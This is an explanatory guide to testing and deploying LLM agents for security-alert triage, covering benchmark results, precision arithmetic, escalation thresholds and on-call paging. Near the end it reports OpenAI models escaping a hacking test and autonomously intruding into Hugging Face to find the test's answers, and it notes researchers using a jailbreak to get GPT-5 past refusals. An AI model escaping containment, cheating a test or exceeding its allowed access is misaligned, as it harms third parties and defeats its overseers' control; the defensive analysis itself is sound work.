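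Self-review made verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had found no new record and was only reinterpreting what it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 wrong. The two methods erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine's false escalations rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification reversed correct detections, reducing the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67.

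The agents also did not investigate more fully before closing an alert than before escalating one. The number of searches before the two verdicts differed by at most 25%. Agents using four of the five methods had seen fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. Those using ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

All five methods missed 26 of the 225 attacks, but at least one method caught each of the other 199. Escalating an alert whenever any method did so would have raised recall to 88%, but it would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

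### AIDA: a verdict, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to break these habits. In each investigation, the same model plays three roles, and a plain program runs the searches. Everything the searches return goes into a ledger that the roles can add to but can't edit. The ledger distinguishes searches that found nothing from searches that failed to run.

The first role, the Strategist, decides what to search for. After at most five searches, it must give a verdict and cite the entries that support it. In one test alert, a user had logged in to her mail seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist classified this as an attack with 0.95 confidence because the logins came too fast for a person typing.

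An Adversary then challenges the verdict. It sees the verdict and the ledger but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it doesn't simply follow that reasoning. In the mail case, it objected that the ledger held no failed login and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same pattern.

A Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It may escalate only on concrete signs of malicious activity. To close an alert, it needs positive evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself. If something important is missing, the Judge can send the case back with a note of what to look for, with a limit of three rounds. The Judge correctly closed the mail alert.

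AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, which would come to roughly $1,090 a day at the invented SOC.

The drop in missed attacks probably comes from the Strategist's instructions, since the debate between the roles doesn't explain it. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and every time it removed a false escalation. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had wanted to close, and it never asked for another round. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, exactly as many as the full system. It also used less than a fifth as many tokens. Its instructions say that a missed attack is far worse than a needless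 escalation, that it should try other searches when one comes back empty, and that a scan may leave no trace except the alert itself. Tsegai and colleagues did not test the wording separately, so this is an inference, but rewriting the prompt is an easy first thing for a SOC to try.

The full system's advantage was that it made fewer false escalations, 1 on the subset compared with the Strategist's 5. That could matter a great deal at a real SOC, where nearly every alert is harmless, but the counts are too small to confirm the difference.

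### Why 3.1% may not hold elsewhere

In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans of a website for hidden pages and weak points. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the intruder was gaining administrator rights, which is far more serious than scanning.

The alerts were also easier to separate than they look. Two detection rules, both for web requests that the server rejected as faulty, produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 220 attacks with no false escalations, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have written that filter without knowing the answers. But on an ordinary website, broken links and badly written programs set off such rules all the time, and ALERT-BENCH barely tests the hard part of triage, which is telling such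 false alarms from the scans. A SOC building its own test set should include harmless and attack-related alerts from the same rules wherever it can, and should check whether a simple filter does as well as the agent.

A second scenario gives some reassurance. It covered a different attack that included password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and only 20 of its 337 alerts (6%) were attack-related. With the same prompts, AIDA caught 19 of those 20 and escalated 2 of the 317 harmless alerts. But both scenarios come from the same family of public datasets, and nobody has reported AIDA's results on a working SOC's alerts.

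Besides GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five open models, using the 300-alert subset:

| Model running AIDA | Attacks caught, of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 246 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 54 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 43 |

The number in each open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, and size doesn't predict the result. Reasoning ability doesn't guarantee a good result either, since GPT-OSS 120B is a reasoning model and missed 39% of the attacks.

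### The Oslo study

A smaller experiment, reported in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), showed an even larger improvement. The researchers gave four inexpensive models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", together with a summary of network activity, and asked for a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. The activity included a real attack, with hundreds of failed logins on a web server, but none of the models answered "malicious". The researchers then put the same models into a fixed workflow. In separate calls, the model chose searches from a short menu, summarised the results, and gave a verdict or asked for one more round. With this workflow, the models recognised the attack in about 93% of runs.

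Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the difference almost entirely to the structure around the model. That goes too far, because the models in the first condition could not search the logs. The failed logins were in the server's login records, which the workflow could search but the summary left out. The instructions for choosing searches also mentioned repeated login failures as something to look for. The experiment shows that a model needs access to the evidence, but it provides little evidence about how to organise an investigation.

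The starting point of 0% also makes the models' performance without the workflow look worse than it was. Two-thirds of their verdicts on the attack were "uncertain", and a sensible SOC would send those to an analyst. If "uncertain" counts as an escalation, the models wrongly closed the attack in 34% of runs without the workflow and in under 2% with it, which is still a large improvement. But this also means escalating many harmless alerts, since 43% of verdicts on the harmless case were "uncertain" even with the workflow. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time but also answered "uncertain" to the harmless case every time, so an analyst would have had to read every alert.

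Eilertsen and colleagues tested each model on only two cases, running it 100 times on one half-hour of attack logs and 100 times on one harmless half-hour. The repetitions show how consistent a model is on those two cases, but the 93% can't be used to estimate how many different attacks it would catch. They call the work a proof of concept.

### Tests of reasoning models

The best published triage scores for strong reasoning models come from SIABench, a test by researchers at Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave the models 100 network alerts, half of them from attacks. GPT-5 caught 48 of the 50 attacks and cleared all 50 harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 attacks and cleared 46 of the harmless alerts.

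These scores are far higher than any the five methods achieved with GPT-4.1, but the task was easier. Each alert came with the slice of recorded network traffic that had triggered it, so the model didn't have to decide where to look, which is where the agents in ALERT-BENCH went wrong. When Jajodia and colleagues set longer investigations with several questions each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in 8 of 25 cases and GPT-5 in 5. GPT-5 also triggered policy-violation errors on some of the material, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, to let it finish. A SOC that uses the model without a jailbreak may encounter refusals that the scores don't reflect.

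Both models date from 2025. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published triage test that names a frontier model released in 2026. Newer models may well do better, but a SOC that buys an agent built on one can rely only on the vendor's figures and its own tests.

### From test scores to a day's work

In ALERT-BENCH, 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated came from the attack. At the invented SOC that figure would be about 8%, with no change in how well the agent works. Precision depends on the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates, then

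precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

AIDA escalated 218 of 225 attack alerts, so r is 96.9%, and 12 of 1,022 harmless ones, so f is 1.17%. The invented SOC receives 10 attack-related alerts and 9,990 harmless ones a day. At these rates, AIDA would escalate 9.7 of the attack-related alerts and 117 of the harmless ones, a total of 127 cases, or 1.3% of the day's alerts. Precision, the share of escalated alerts that are attack-related, would be 7.6%. AIDA escalated a much larger share of alerts in the test, 18.4%, mainly because 18% of the test alerts were attacks.

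The same conversion reorders the other results:

| Agent and test | Attacks missed in test | Harmless alerts escalated in test | Attacks escalated per day | Harmless alerts escalated per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt, ALERT-BENCH | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 | 6.0 | 10 | 38% |
| AIDA, ALERT-BENCH | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | 9.7 | 117 | 7.6% |
| AIDA, second scenario | 1 of 20 | 2 of 317 | 9.5 | 63 | 13% |
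| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SIABench | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 10 | 799 | 1.2% |
| AWS agent, SIR-Bench | 14 of 475 | 85 of 319 | 9.7 | 2,662 | 0.4% |

AIDA and the AWS agent missed almost the same share of attacks, but the AWS agent would send analysts more than 20 times as many harmless cases. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about 55 analysts. The comparison puts the AWS agent at a disadvantage, because AWS engineers designed its harmless test cases to look suspicious and most alerts in a real SOC don't. The harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH are probably easier to dismiss than a real SOC's, since three rules for routine events such as mail logins produced 96% of them. A SOC can't know where its own alerts fall between these two test sets until it runs the agent on them.

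The conversion is almost meaningless when the sample of harmless alerts is small. GPT-5 is missing from the table because it escalated none of the 50 harmless alerts in SIABench, which would imply perfect precision. But an agent that wrongly escalates 5% of harmless alerts would escalate none in a sample of 50 about one time in 13, and at the invented SOC it would escalate 500 harmless alerts a day. Even with 1,022 harmless alerts, AIDA's result is compatible with about 70 to 200 false escalations a day.

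Vendors and researchers often publish only a single percentage, which isn't enough for this calculation. For example, *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.2% accuracy at sorting alerts into four levels of risk, but that figure doesn't show how many critical alerts the system rated low. A customer should ask for four counts: attacks escalated, attacks closed, harmless alerts escalated and harmless alerts closed. It can then calculate the result for its own base rate.

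### The pass mark and shadow mode

The SOC should write down its pass mark before it sees the results, because a team that has already bought a product will find reasons to accept a disappointing score. The invented SOC might require that the agent miss no more than 5% of the replayed attacks and escalate no more than 2% of harmless alerts, or about 200 a day. It might also list a few attacks that the agent must never miss, such as the theft of an administrator's password. The balance between misses and workload depends on the SOC's threshold for escalation, which the next section covers. It helps to have some analysts take the same test, since an agent that misses 5% of the attacks may be an improvement if the analysts miss 12%.

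AIDA appears to pass both tests, but 7 misses in 225 alerts are compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from 1.5% to 6%, and most of those alerts came from a single scanning campaign. Applying the 5% threshold strictly would mean testing AIDA on more attacks.

An agent that passes moves on to shadow mode. It investigates every live alert and the SOC stores its verdicts, while analysts work as before. Analysts shouldn't see these verdicts, because one who knows that the agent has called an alert harmless may agree with it for that reason, and her agreement then wouldn't be independent evidence that the agent was right.

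Shadow mode is very good at measuring false escalations. In one day, the agent in the invented SOC would judge 9,990 harmless alerts, nearly ten times as many as ALERT-BENCH contains, and all typical of the SOC where it will work. Shadow mode also reveals faults that a replay can hide, such as logs that arrive an hour late or a search that times out on busy mornings.

The shadow period is much worse at measuring misses. At 10 attack-related alerts a day, the agent would need six days to receive 59 of them. Successful attacks in the Illinois data were a tenth as frequent, and at that rate it would need two months. Even then, the SOC would know about only the attacks that its analysts had recognised, which is the same problem that past tickets have. To get round this, the SOC can stage a few attacks on test machines during the shadow period without telling the analysts on shift. This tests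 whether the agent and the analysts can each pick the attacks out of live traffic.

### Testing again after a change

A pass applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and log sources that was tested. AIDA's prompts and protocol were the same for all six models in the table above, but the models caught anywhere from 5 to all 54 of the attacks. A team that counted only missed attacks would have seen a switch from GPT-4.1 to Gemma4 31B as an improvement, even though false escalations increased thirtyfold.

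Small changes to a prompt can matter as much. Jajodia and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, failed to use its tools correctly until they added an instruction to run the required calls before answering. So a prompt edit made for another purpose, such as shortening the case summaries, could also change verdicts.

A SOC can't always choose when to change models. Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet by October 2025, before Jajodia and colleagues could try it on their newest tasks. The vendor of a finished product may swap the model without telling customers, so the contract should require notice and enough time to rerun the replayed attacks before the new version closes any alerts.

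Each retest should include several runs, because the same agent can give different verdicts on the same alert. Begimher and colleagues ran theirs ten times over two weeks and saw scores vary by one to three percentage points. The SOC should also keep some cases away from whoever writes the prompts. Tsegai and colleagues tuned AIDA on 170 alerts that they left out of the scoring. If a team keeps adjusting its prompt until the agent passes on the same 59 attacks, the agent will be good at those 59, but the team will need to stage new attacks to learn how it handles others.

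## Setting when a case goes to a person, and making sure it arrives

Even after an agent has passed its tests, the SOC needs to set a cut-off for how likely an attack must be before an analyst reviews the case. It can calculate the cut-off from the cost of a review and the cost of a missed attack. In practice, the number of analysts usually matters more than either cost, but the calculation shows what the SOC gives up when it has too few analysts.

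### The cost of a review and the cost of a miss

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, R the cost of a review, M the cost of missing an attack, and d the chance that the reviewer recognises an attack when she sees one. Escalating always costs R. It saves M only if the alert is attack-related and the reviewer recognises it, which happens with probability p × d. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

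p × d × M > R, or equivalently p > R / (M × d).

Suppose a 15-minute review costs $25, a missed attack costs $50,000, and analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review. The threshold is 25 / 45,000, or about 0.056%, which is 1 alert in 1,800. At the invented SOC, 1 alert in 1,000 is attack-related, so an alert that nobody has examined is above the threshold. On cost alone, all 10,000 daily alerts should go to a person. The reviews would cost $250,000 a day and save $450,000 on average, but they would take 2,500 hours, which would require more than 300 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

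An agent helps because its investigation changes p. At the error rates from ALERT-BENCH, an alert that AIDA has closed has about a 0.003% chance of being attack-related. For Direct-Prompt, which missed 40% of attacks, the figure is 0.04%. Whether a person should read those closed alerts as well depends on the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a missed attack | Threshold | Worth reading all of AIDA's closures? | Worth reading all of Direct-Prompt's? |
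|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.56% | No | No |
| $50,000 | 0.056% | No | No |
| $500,000 | 0.0056% | No | Yes |
| $5,000,000 | 0.00056% | Yes | Yes |

At $50,000, the rule would leave Direct-Prompt's closures unread, although they include four attacks a day, because reading nearly 10,000 closed alerts to find those four costs more than the attacks do. This doesn't justify using Direct-Prompt, since a better agent would avoid most of the loss for far less.

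The cost of a miss, M, is the least certain number in the calculation, and it varies widely within one organisation. A stolen administrator's password could cost millions, while malware on a meeting-room display might take an afternoon to fix. A SOC should therefore set separate thresholds for different machines and accounts. M is also lower when an analyst is already reading other alerts from the same attack, since missing one more does less harm.

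### Analyst hours set the real limit

At the escalation rate in AIDA's tests, the invented SOC would have about 130 escalations a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 32.5 hours. An analyst who spends six hours of her shift on cases can review 24, so the SOC would need five or six analysts on duty every day, including weekends, and about eight on the payroll.

If only four analysts are on duty, they review 96 cases a day and leave 34, so nearly 240 are waiting after a week. An escalated case that nobody reads is in effect closed without anyone deciding to close it. The SOC does better to raise its escalation threshold and choose which cases to leave unreviewed.

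It can rank cases by the value of a minute of review, p × d × M / t, where t is the expected review time, and work down the list until the review hours run out. If d is 0.9, a one-hour review of a server with a 2% chance of an intruder, where a miss would cost $500,000, is worth $150 a minute. A ten-minute review of a laptop with a 10% chance of malware and $20,000 at stake is worth $180 a minute, so it should come first. An urgent case may have to be reviewed ahead of its rank, because the formula ignores how fast the damage grows.

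*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi, 2026) also treats triage as a choice under limited capacity and unequal error costs. It compares three machine-learning methods, none of them a language model, under a cap on needless escalations. All three stayed within the cap at the main setting. The fraction of benign escalations was 0.000 for a policy that learned from rewards, 0.007 for a model that flags departures from normal alerts, and 0.041 for one that isolates unusual patterns. A policy that escalated nothing would also satisfy the cap, so these figures are useful only alongside each method's recall.

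Average hours also understate the staffing a SOC needs, because cases arrive unevenly. Suppose two analysts are on duty round the clock, cases arrive at random, and review times average 15 minutes but vary. With 130 cases a day, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 13 minutes before review starts. With 180 cases a day, the analysts can still barely keep up, but the average wait is nearly two hours. A SOC that fills every analyst hour with escalations will have long queues on ordinary days and much longer ones during an attack.

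Grouping related alerts into one case saves a lot of this time, but *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) describes its limits. Grouping too aggressively hides real attacks, and safer grouping often still leaves more alerts than analysts can investigate. The paper also models an attacker who adapts to the way defenders rank alerts. Such an attacker can evade a fixed cut-off by keeping every step just below it.

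One defence is to assess alerts from the same machine or account together. Twenty alerts that each have a 0.03% chance of being attack-related all fall below the 0.056% threshold. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is attack-related is about 0.6%, roughly ten times the threshold. If they all have the same harmless cause, such as a badly written backup script, the combined risk may be no higher than for one alert. The SOC can have the agent investigate all twenty as a single case to find out whether they share such a cause.

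### What the agent's confidence is worth

The cost rule needs a value of p for each alert, and most agents supply a confidence figure that looks like one. Models tend to give round figures such as 0.9 or 0.95, which are too coarse for the rule even when they are accurate. Taken literally, an agent that closes an alert with 99% confidence accepts a 1% chance of an attack, which is 18 times the threshold. It would have to be 99.94% confident to close any alert under the rule.

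An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out to be attacks. To check this, the SOC can record the agent's score for every alert during the shadow period and for every staged attack, and sort the scores into bands. If a is the share of attacks that fall in a band, h the share of harmless alerts that do, and b the base rate, then the real probability of an attack in that band is

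b × a / (b × a + (1 − b) × h).

With some invented results, the calculation looks like this:

| Agent's score for "attack" | Share of staged attacks | Share of harmless alerts | Alerts per day | Real probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 70% | 0.2% | 27 | 26% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | 0.8% | 82 | 2.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7% | 9% | 900 | 0.08% |
| Below 0.1 | 3% | 90% | 8,991 | 0.003% |

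Calibration measured at one base rate of attacks doesn't carry over to another. Here, an alert scored 0.9 has about a one in four chance of being an attack. In a test where half the alerts were attacks, 99.7% of the alerts in the same score band would have been attacks, so a vendor could truthfully describe this agent's high scores as reliable.

The scores are still useful because they rank the alerts sensibly. Under the cost rule, the SOC should escalate every alert scored 0.1 or more, but the 900 alerts between 0.1 and 0.5 would take 225 hours to review and contain less than one attack a day. Reviewing the alerts scored 0.5 or more takes 27 hours, which leaves time for about 20 of the 900. The SOC can choose those 20 by the importance of the machine or account.

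Each band needs enough attacks to give a reliable estimate. With 59 staged attacks, 7% is four attacks, so one more or fewer would change the estimate by a quarter. The SOC should repeat this check each time it retests the agent. The majority verdicts in ALERT-BENCH showed that asking the same model several times is a poor substitute for this check.

### What an "uncertain" verdict should trigger

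The joint guidance recommends escalating every uncertain case, which is safe for the individual case but can overwhelm the analysts. If the agent labelled harmless activity "uncertain" as often as the Oslo workflow did, the invented SOC's analysts would receive about 4,300 harmless cases a day.

An "uncertain" verdict is more useful if the agent has to name what it is missing, because the remedy depends on the reason. If logs are late, the agent can wait and search again. If a search failed, it can retry, and it should report a repeated failure to the engineer who maintains the connection. If the agent lacks local knowledge, as with the Lisbon login, it can send a short question to the accountant's manager. It should not email the accountant herself, because anyone who had stolen her account could reply and confirm the trip.

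Cases with conflicting evidence should go to a person, in the order given by the ranking above, because an analyst's judgement might settle the conflict when another search may not. Every other uncertain case needs a time limit, perhaps an hour for ordinary accounts and a few minutes for administrators, after which it joins the analysts' queue. It should never be closed because the time ran out.

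### Learning from analysts which alerts to hand over

The cost rule assumes that analysts recognise 90% of attacks, whatever the type of alert. But they might catch 95% of phishing and only half of the attacks that involve obscure cloud permissions. For those cloud attacks, d is 0.5 and the threshold rises from 0.056% to 0.1%, because a review is less likely to help. A SOC could estimate such differences by hand or have a system learn them.

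In learning to defer, designers train a model that makes decisions and a policy for when a person should decide instead. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) describes this policy as determining who decides, and when. Some older methods apply a fixed penalty for each case the model hands over, as if the person's answer were always equally good. Newer methods compare the model with the person. A SOC would start training with past alerts for which it has the model's verdict, the analyst's verdict and, as far as possible, the truth. The policy learns which kinds of alert each gets wrong, and hands a case over when the expected saving from the analyst's judgement exceeds the cost of her time.

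When several analysts have limited hours, the best person for a case may already be busy. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) takes those limits into account when assigning cases. It tests the method on financial fraud, in six scenarios that vary the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of error. In its set-up, as in a SOC, people see only the cases that a first model has flagged. If an agent keeps learning from analysts but closes 98% of alerts itself, they correct it only on the other 2%, and it learns nothing from the attacks it closes by mistake. The SOC has to send analysts some closed alerts as well, or the policy will become more and more confident in errors that nobody corrects.

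*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer with human feedback* (Jalalvand, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to a SOC. Their system assigns priorities to alerts, defers some to an analyst, and uses the analyst's feedback to adjust what it defers next time. On UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, they report 13–16% higher accuracy on critical alerts than the methods they compared it with, and 37% fewer deferrals. On CICIDS2017, another public dataset, they report 60–67% higher accuracy on critical alerts, and the system assigned the wrong priority to 98% fewer high-priority alerts.

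A SOC wants a system that hands over fewer cases and makes fewer mistakes, but these results are improvements relative to other methods, so a SOC can't use them to estimate how many attacks it would miss. Both datasets come from test networks and are about a decade old, so they provide little evidence of how well the system would work with feedback from tired analysts who sometimes disagree. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support leaving security-critical decisions entirely to AI. Until someone tests learned deferral on a working SOC's alerts, a fixed rule that the team can read and change seems the safer place to start.

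### Getting the case to someone who is awake

An escalation has no effect until a person reads it. OpenNMS (2026), which makes network-monitoring software, lists some places where alarms go unread: a console nobody watches, an email folder with 4,000 messages, or a channel somebody muted during the last flood of alerts. These alarms would all still count as successful detections in the agent's test scores.

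Severity determines who receives a case and how quickly. It should combine the likelihood of an attack with the damage it could do and how much worse that damage gets with delay. An agent that bases severity on its confidence alone will give a low rating to a 26% chance that an intruder has an administrator's password, even though that case is urgent enough to wake someone up.

Very few cases can do so, though. If the 27 alerts a day that score 0.9 or more arrive evenly, nine of them fall in an eight-hour night. An on-call analyst who gets nine calls a night will soon start to sleep through them. The SOC should reserve paging, meaning a call or alarm that continues until the person responds, for cases where waiting until morning would change the outcome. The invented SOC might use these rules:

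| Severity | Example | Who gets it | Time to acknowledge | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Signs of an intruder using an administrator's account | On-call analyst by phone, at any hour | 5 minutes | Call a second analyst, then the SOC manager 5 minutes later |
| High | An odd login followed by a new mail-forwarding rule | Analyst on duty, or on-call analyst by phone at night | 15 minutes | Treat as critical |
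| Medium | Unusual program on one laptop, no sign of spread | The shift's queue | 4 hours | Move to the top of the queue and message the shift lead |
| Low | Failed scan of a public website | The shift's queue | Next working day | Shift lead decides |

The system uses timers because a message can be sent without anyone seeing it. The analyst has to press a button to accept the case, and if she doesn't do so before the timer runs out, the system tries someone else. If each person misses one call in ten, and the misses are independent, three people called in turn would all miss the case one time in a thousand. But a wrong date in the on-call rota or a fault at the phone company could affect all three, so the last step should use a different channel, such as an outside answering service with a printed list of numbers.

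People also accept a page and fall asleep again. A second timer can run from acceptance until the analyst records her first step in the ticket. The timestamps also help if the organisation later has to show whether it met a legal deadline for reporting a breach.

If nobody answers, the SOC has to rely on the authority it has granted in advance. At the invented SOC, the agent may isolate a laptop at night by itself, so it does that and keeps calling. It may not isolate a server, so the SOC might give a managed provider or the server team's on-call engineer permission in advance to act.

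Each alert added to a case should also prompt a new severity rating. Otherwise, an agent may reasonably rate the first alert in an attack "low" and leave the case at that rating as ten related alerts join it. A rise to "critical" should page someone just as a new critical case would. To test these arrangements, the SOC can plant a harmless alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long a person takes to open it.

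### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented delivery failure so far happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. The attackers were the OpenAI models mentioned earlier, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to that test. No person directed the attack, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

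Investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions, from early on Thursday 9 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July. Roughly two and a half days of this activity took place inside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 actions on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday, so about two-thirds of the activity fell on the weekend, when most offices are empty.

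Hugging Face uses language models to triage its security records and separate real signals from noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits this system with revealing the attack by connecting signals it had picked up separately. The disclosure also lists the company's repairs, including a change to its alerting so that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Before this change, such signals were probably not reaching people at weekends.

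On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Security firms that analysed it describe the failure in similar terms. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* and Miggo both report that the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but failed to raise the alert's criticality or page the on-call team. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* says the finding did not seem critical enough to wake the response team in time.

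noze disagrees on one point. It agrees that the criticality stayed too low, but says that the signals never came together while the attack was running. The company's own disclosure attributes the detection to the correlation of signals, which favours the other three. The difference matters to anyone drawing lessons from the case. If the signals never came together, the company needed better triage. If they did, it needed a better rule for severity and a phone that rang.

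Hatagale says that the missing page delayed the response but doesn't say by how much. He also reports that the attacker went from one compromised machine to full control of several internal clusters (groups of servers) in about 13 hours, and noze dates a decisive step to 22:43 UTC on Saturday. A responder called that morning might have stopped the attack before then, if the evidence was already strong enough to justify the call.

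Rob Lee, a former chief of research at SANS who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's report, writes for SANS that the early probes in the Hugging Face incident were low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for escalation. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, says it had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes. A threshold applied to each alert separately is bound to do badly against such an attack, and this is the strongest practical reason for rating related alerts together.

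To judge whether the severity rule was bad, an outsider would also need to know how often the triage system had built an equally convincing case around activity that turned out to be harmless. Paging someone each time would have exhausted the on-call team if this happened every weekend, but if it had happened only twice in a year, the decision not to page was clearly a mistake.

The damage was limited. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. But Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The loss was small largely because of the attacker's aims, and a ransomware gang given the same weekend would have behaved differently. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the technical account, told Fortune that the agent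 had run every destructive cloud command in a rehearsal mode that changes nothing.

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that the breach came from its own test only on 20 July, when it asked for help revoking some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

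### When the model refuses to look

The responders ran into a second problem once they were awake. They wanted language models to reconstruct what had happened from the attacker's log, and they first tried leading models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material, because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hatagale and noze both identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

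The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own servers. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The log also contained stolen passwords and keys, and self-hosting meant the team could analyse it without sending them outside the company.

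The company advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before an incident. Some providers offer vetted security teams wider access to their models, and SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lee argues that an exception process is no substitute for a fallback model that the team has already tested. He is right about the timing, since an application that takes a week can't help a team that must respond the same night. A SOC that already has wider access avoids this delay, but it still depends on a provider that can change its safeguards without consulting it.

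A self-hosted model needs testing as much as any other. The open models that ran AIDA differed enormously, so a SOC can't rely on downloading whichever one is available. It also needs hardware that can run the model and someone on call who knows how to start it.

Refusals can affect everyday triage too, as GPT-5's policy errors in SIABench suggest. Alerts that contain real attack code are the most likely to cause one. If the software around the agent treats a refusal as an empty answer and moves on, the SOC will miss some of its most important cases. The software should instead treat a refusal as a failed investigation and send the alert to the fallback model at once, then to a person if that model also refuses. A sudden cluster of refusals on alerts from one machine is itself a reason to page someone.

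## Reviewing a case the agent has escalated

An analyst who opens an escalated case has about 15 minutes to decide whether the agent is right. At the invented SOC, the agent escalates some cases as suspected attacks. It must also escalate others, such as alerts about administrators and servers, even when its verdict is "harmless", because it isn't allowed to close them. If the analyst wrongly accepts a verdict of "attack", she may take a server offline unnecessarily, and if she wrongly accepts "harmless", she closes the case on a real intrusion.

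### What the case file has to contain

An analyst can't check the agent's work from its summary alone. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), an account of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors.

Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up a checklist for SOC reports from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Under the checklist, a report should give the source of each piece of evidence and how the analyst obtained it. The practitioners also wanted reports to state their assumptions and the scope of the investigation. They complained that reports often don't document how the analyst examined other explanations, such as a false alarm. One wanted a third party to be able to reproduce the reasoning.

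An agent can meet these demands more easily than a busy person, because software can log every search as it runs. A complete file would contain the following:

| Part of the file | What it should show | What the analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original alert | The full record, the detection rule, and the time with its time zone | Notice details that the agent's summary leaves out |
| Each search | The exact query, log source and time window | Run it again |
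| Result of each search | The records found, "none found", or "failed" with the error | Tell an empty result from a broken search |
| Evidence for and against an attack | A link from each claim to a record | Check the claim without hunting for its source |
| What the agent did not examine | Missing logs, skipped searches, unanswered questions | Decide whether a gap matters |
| Proposed verdict | Attack, harmless or uncertain, with a confidence level and a recommended action | Compare it with her own view |

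The program that runs the searches should write the search entries, as in AIDA's ledger, because a model can misreport its own searches. The list of what the agent did not examine is harder to produce, because the agent can't list possibilities it didn't consider. The SOC can write a standard list of checks for each type of alert and have the program mark the ones the agent skipped.

### A summary built on the wrong hour

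Suppose an administrator's account signs in to the backup server at 02:14 one night in July, from a workstation it has not used before. The agent investigates and sends the case to an analyst with this summary:

> The sign-in fits the account's role and coincides with overnight maintenance. No related activity followed on the server or the account. The proposed verdict is harmless, with a confidence of 0.92.

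The original alert gives the time as 02:14 British Summer Time, which is 01:14 UTC. The search log reads:

| Line | Search | Time window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
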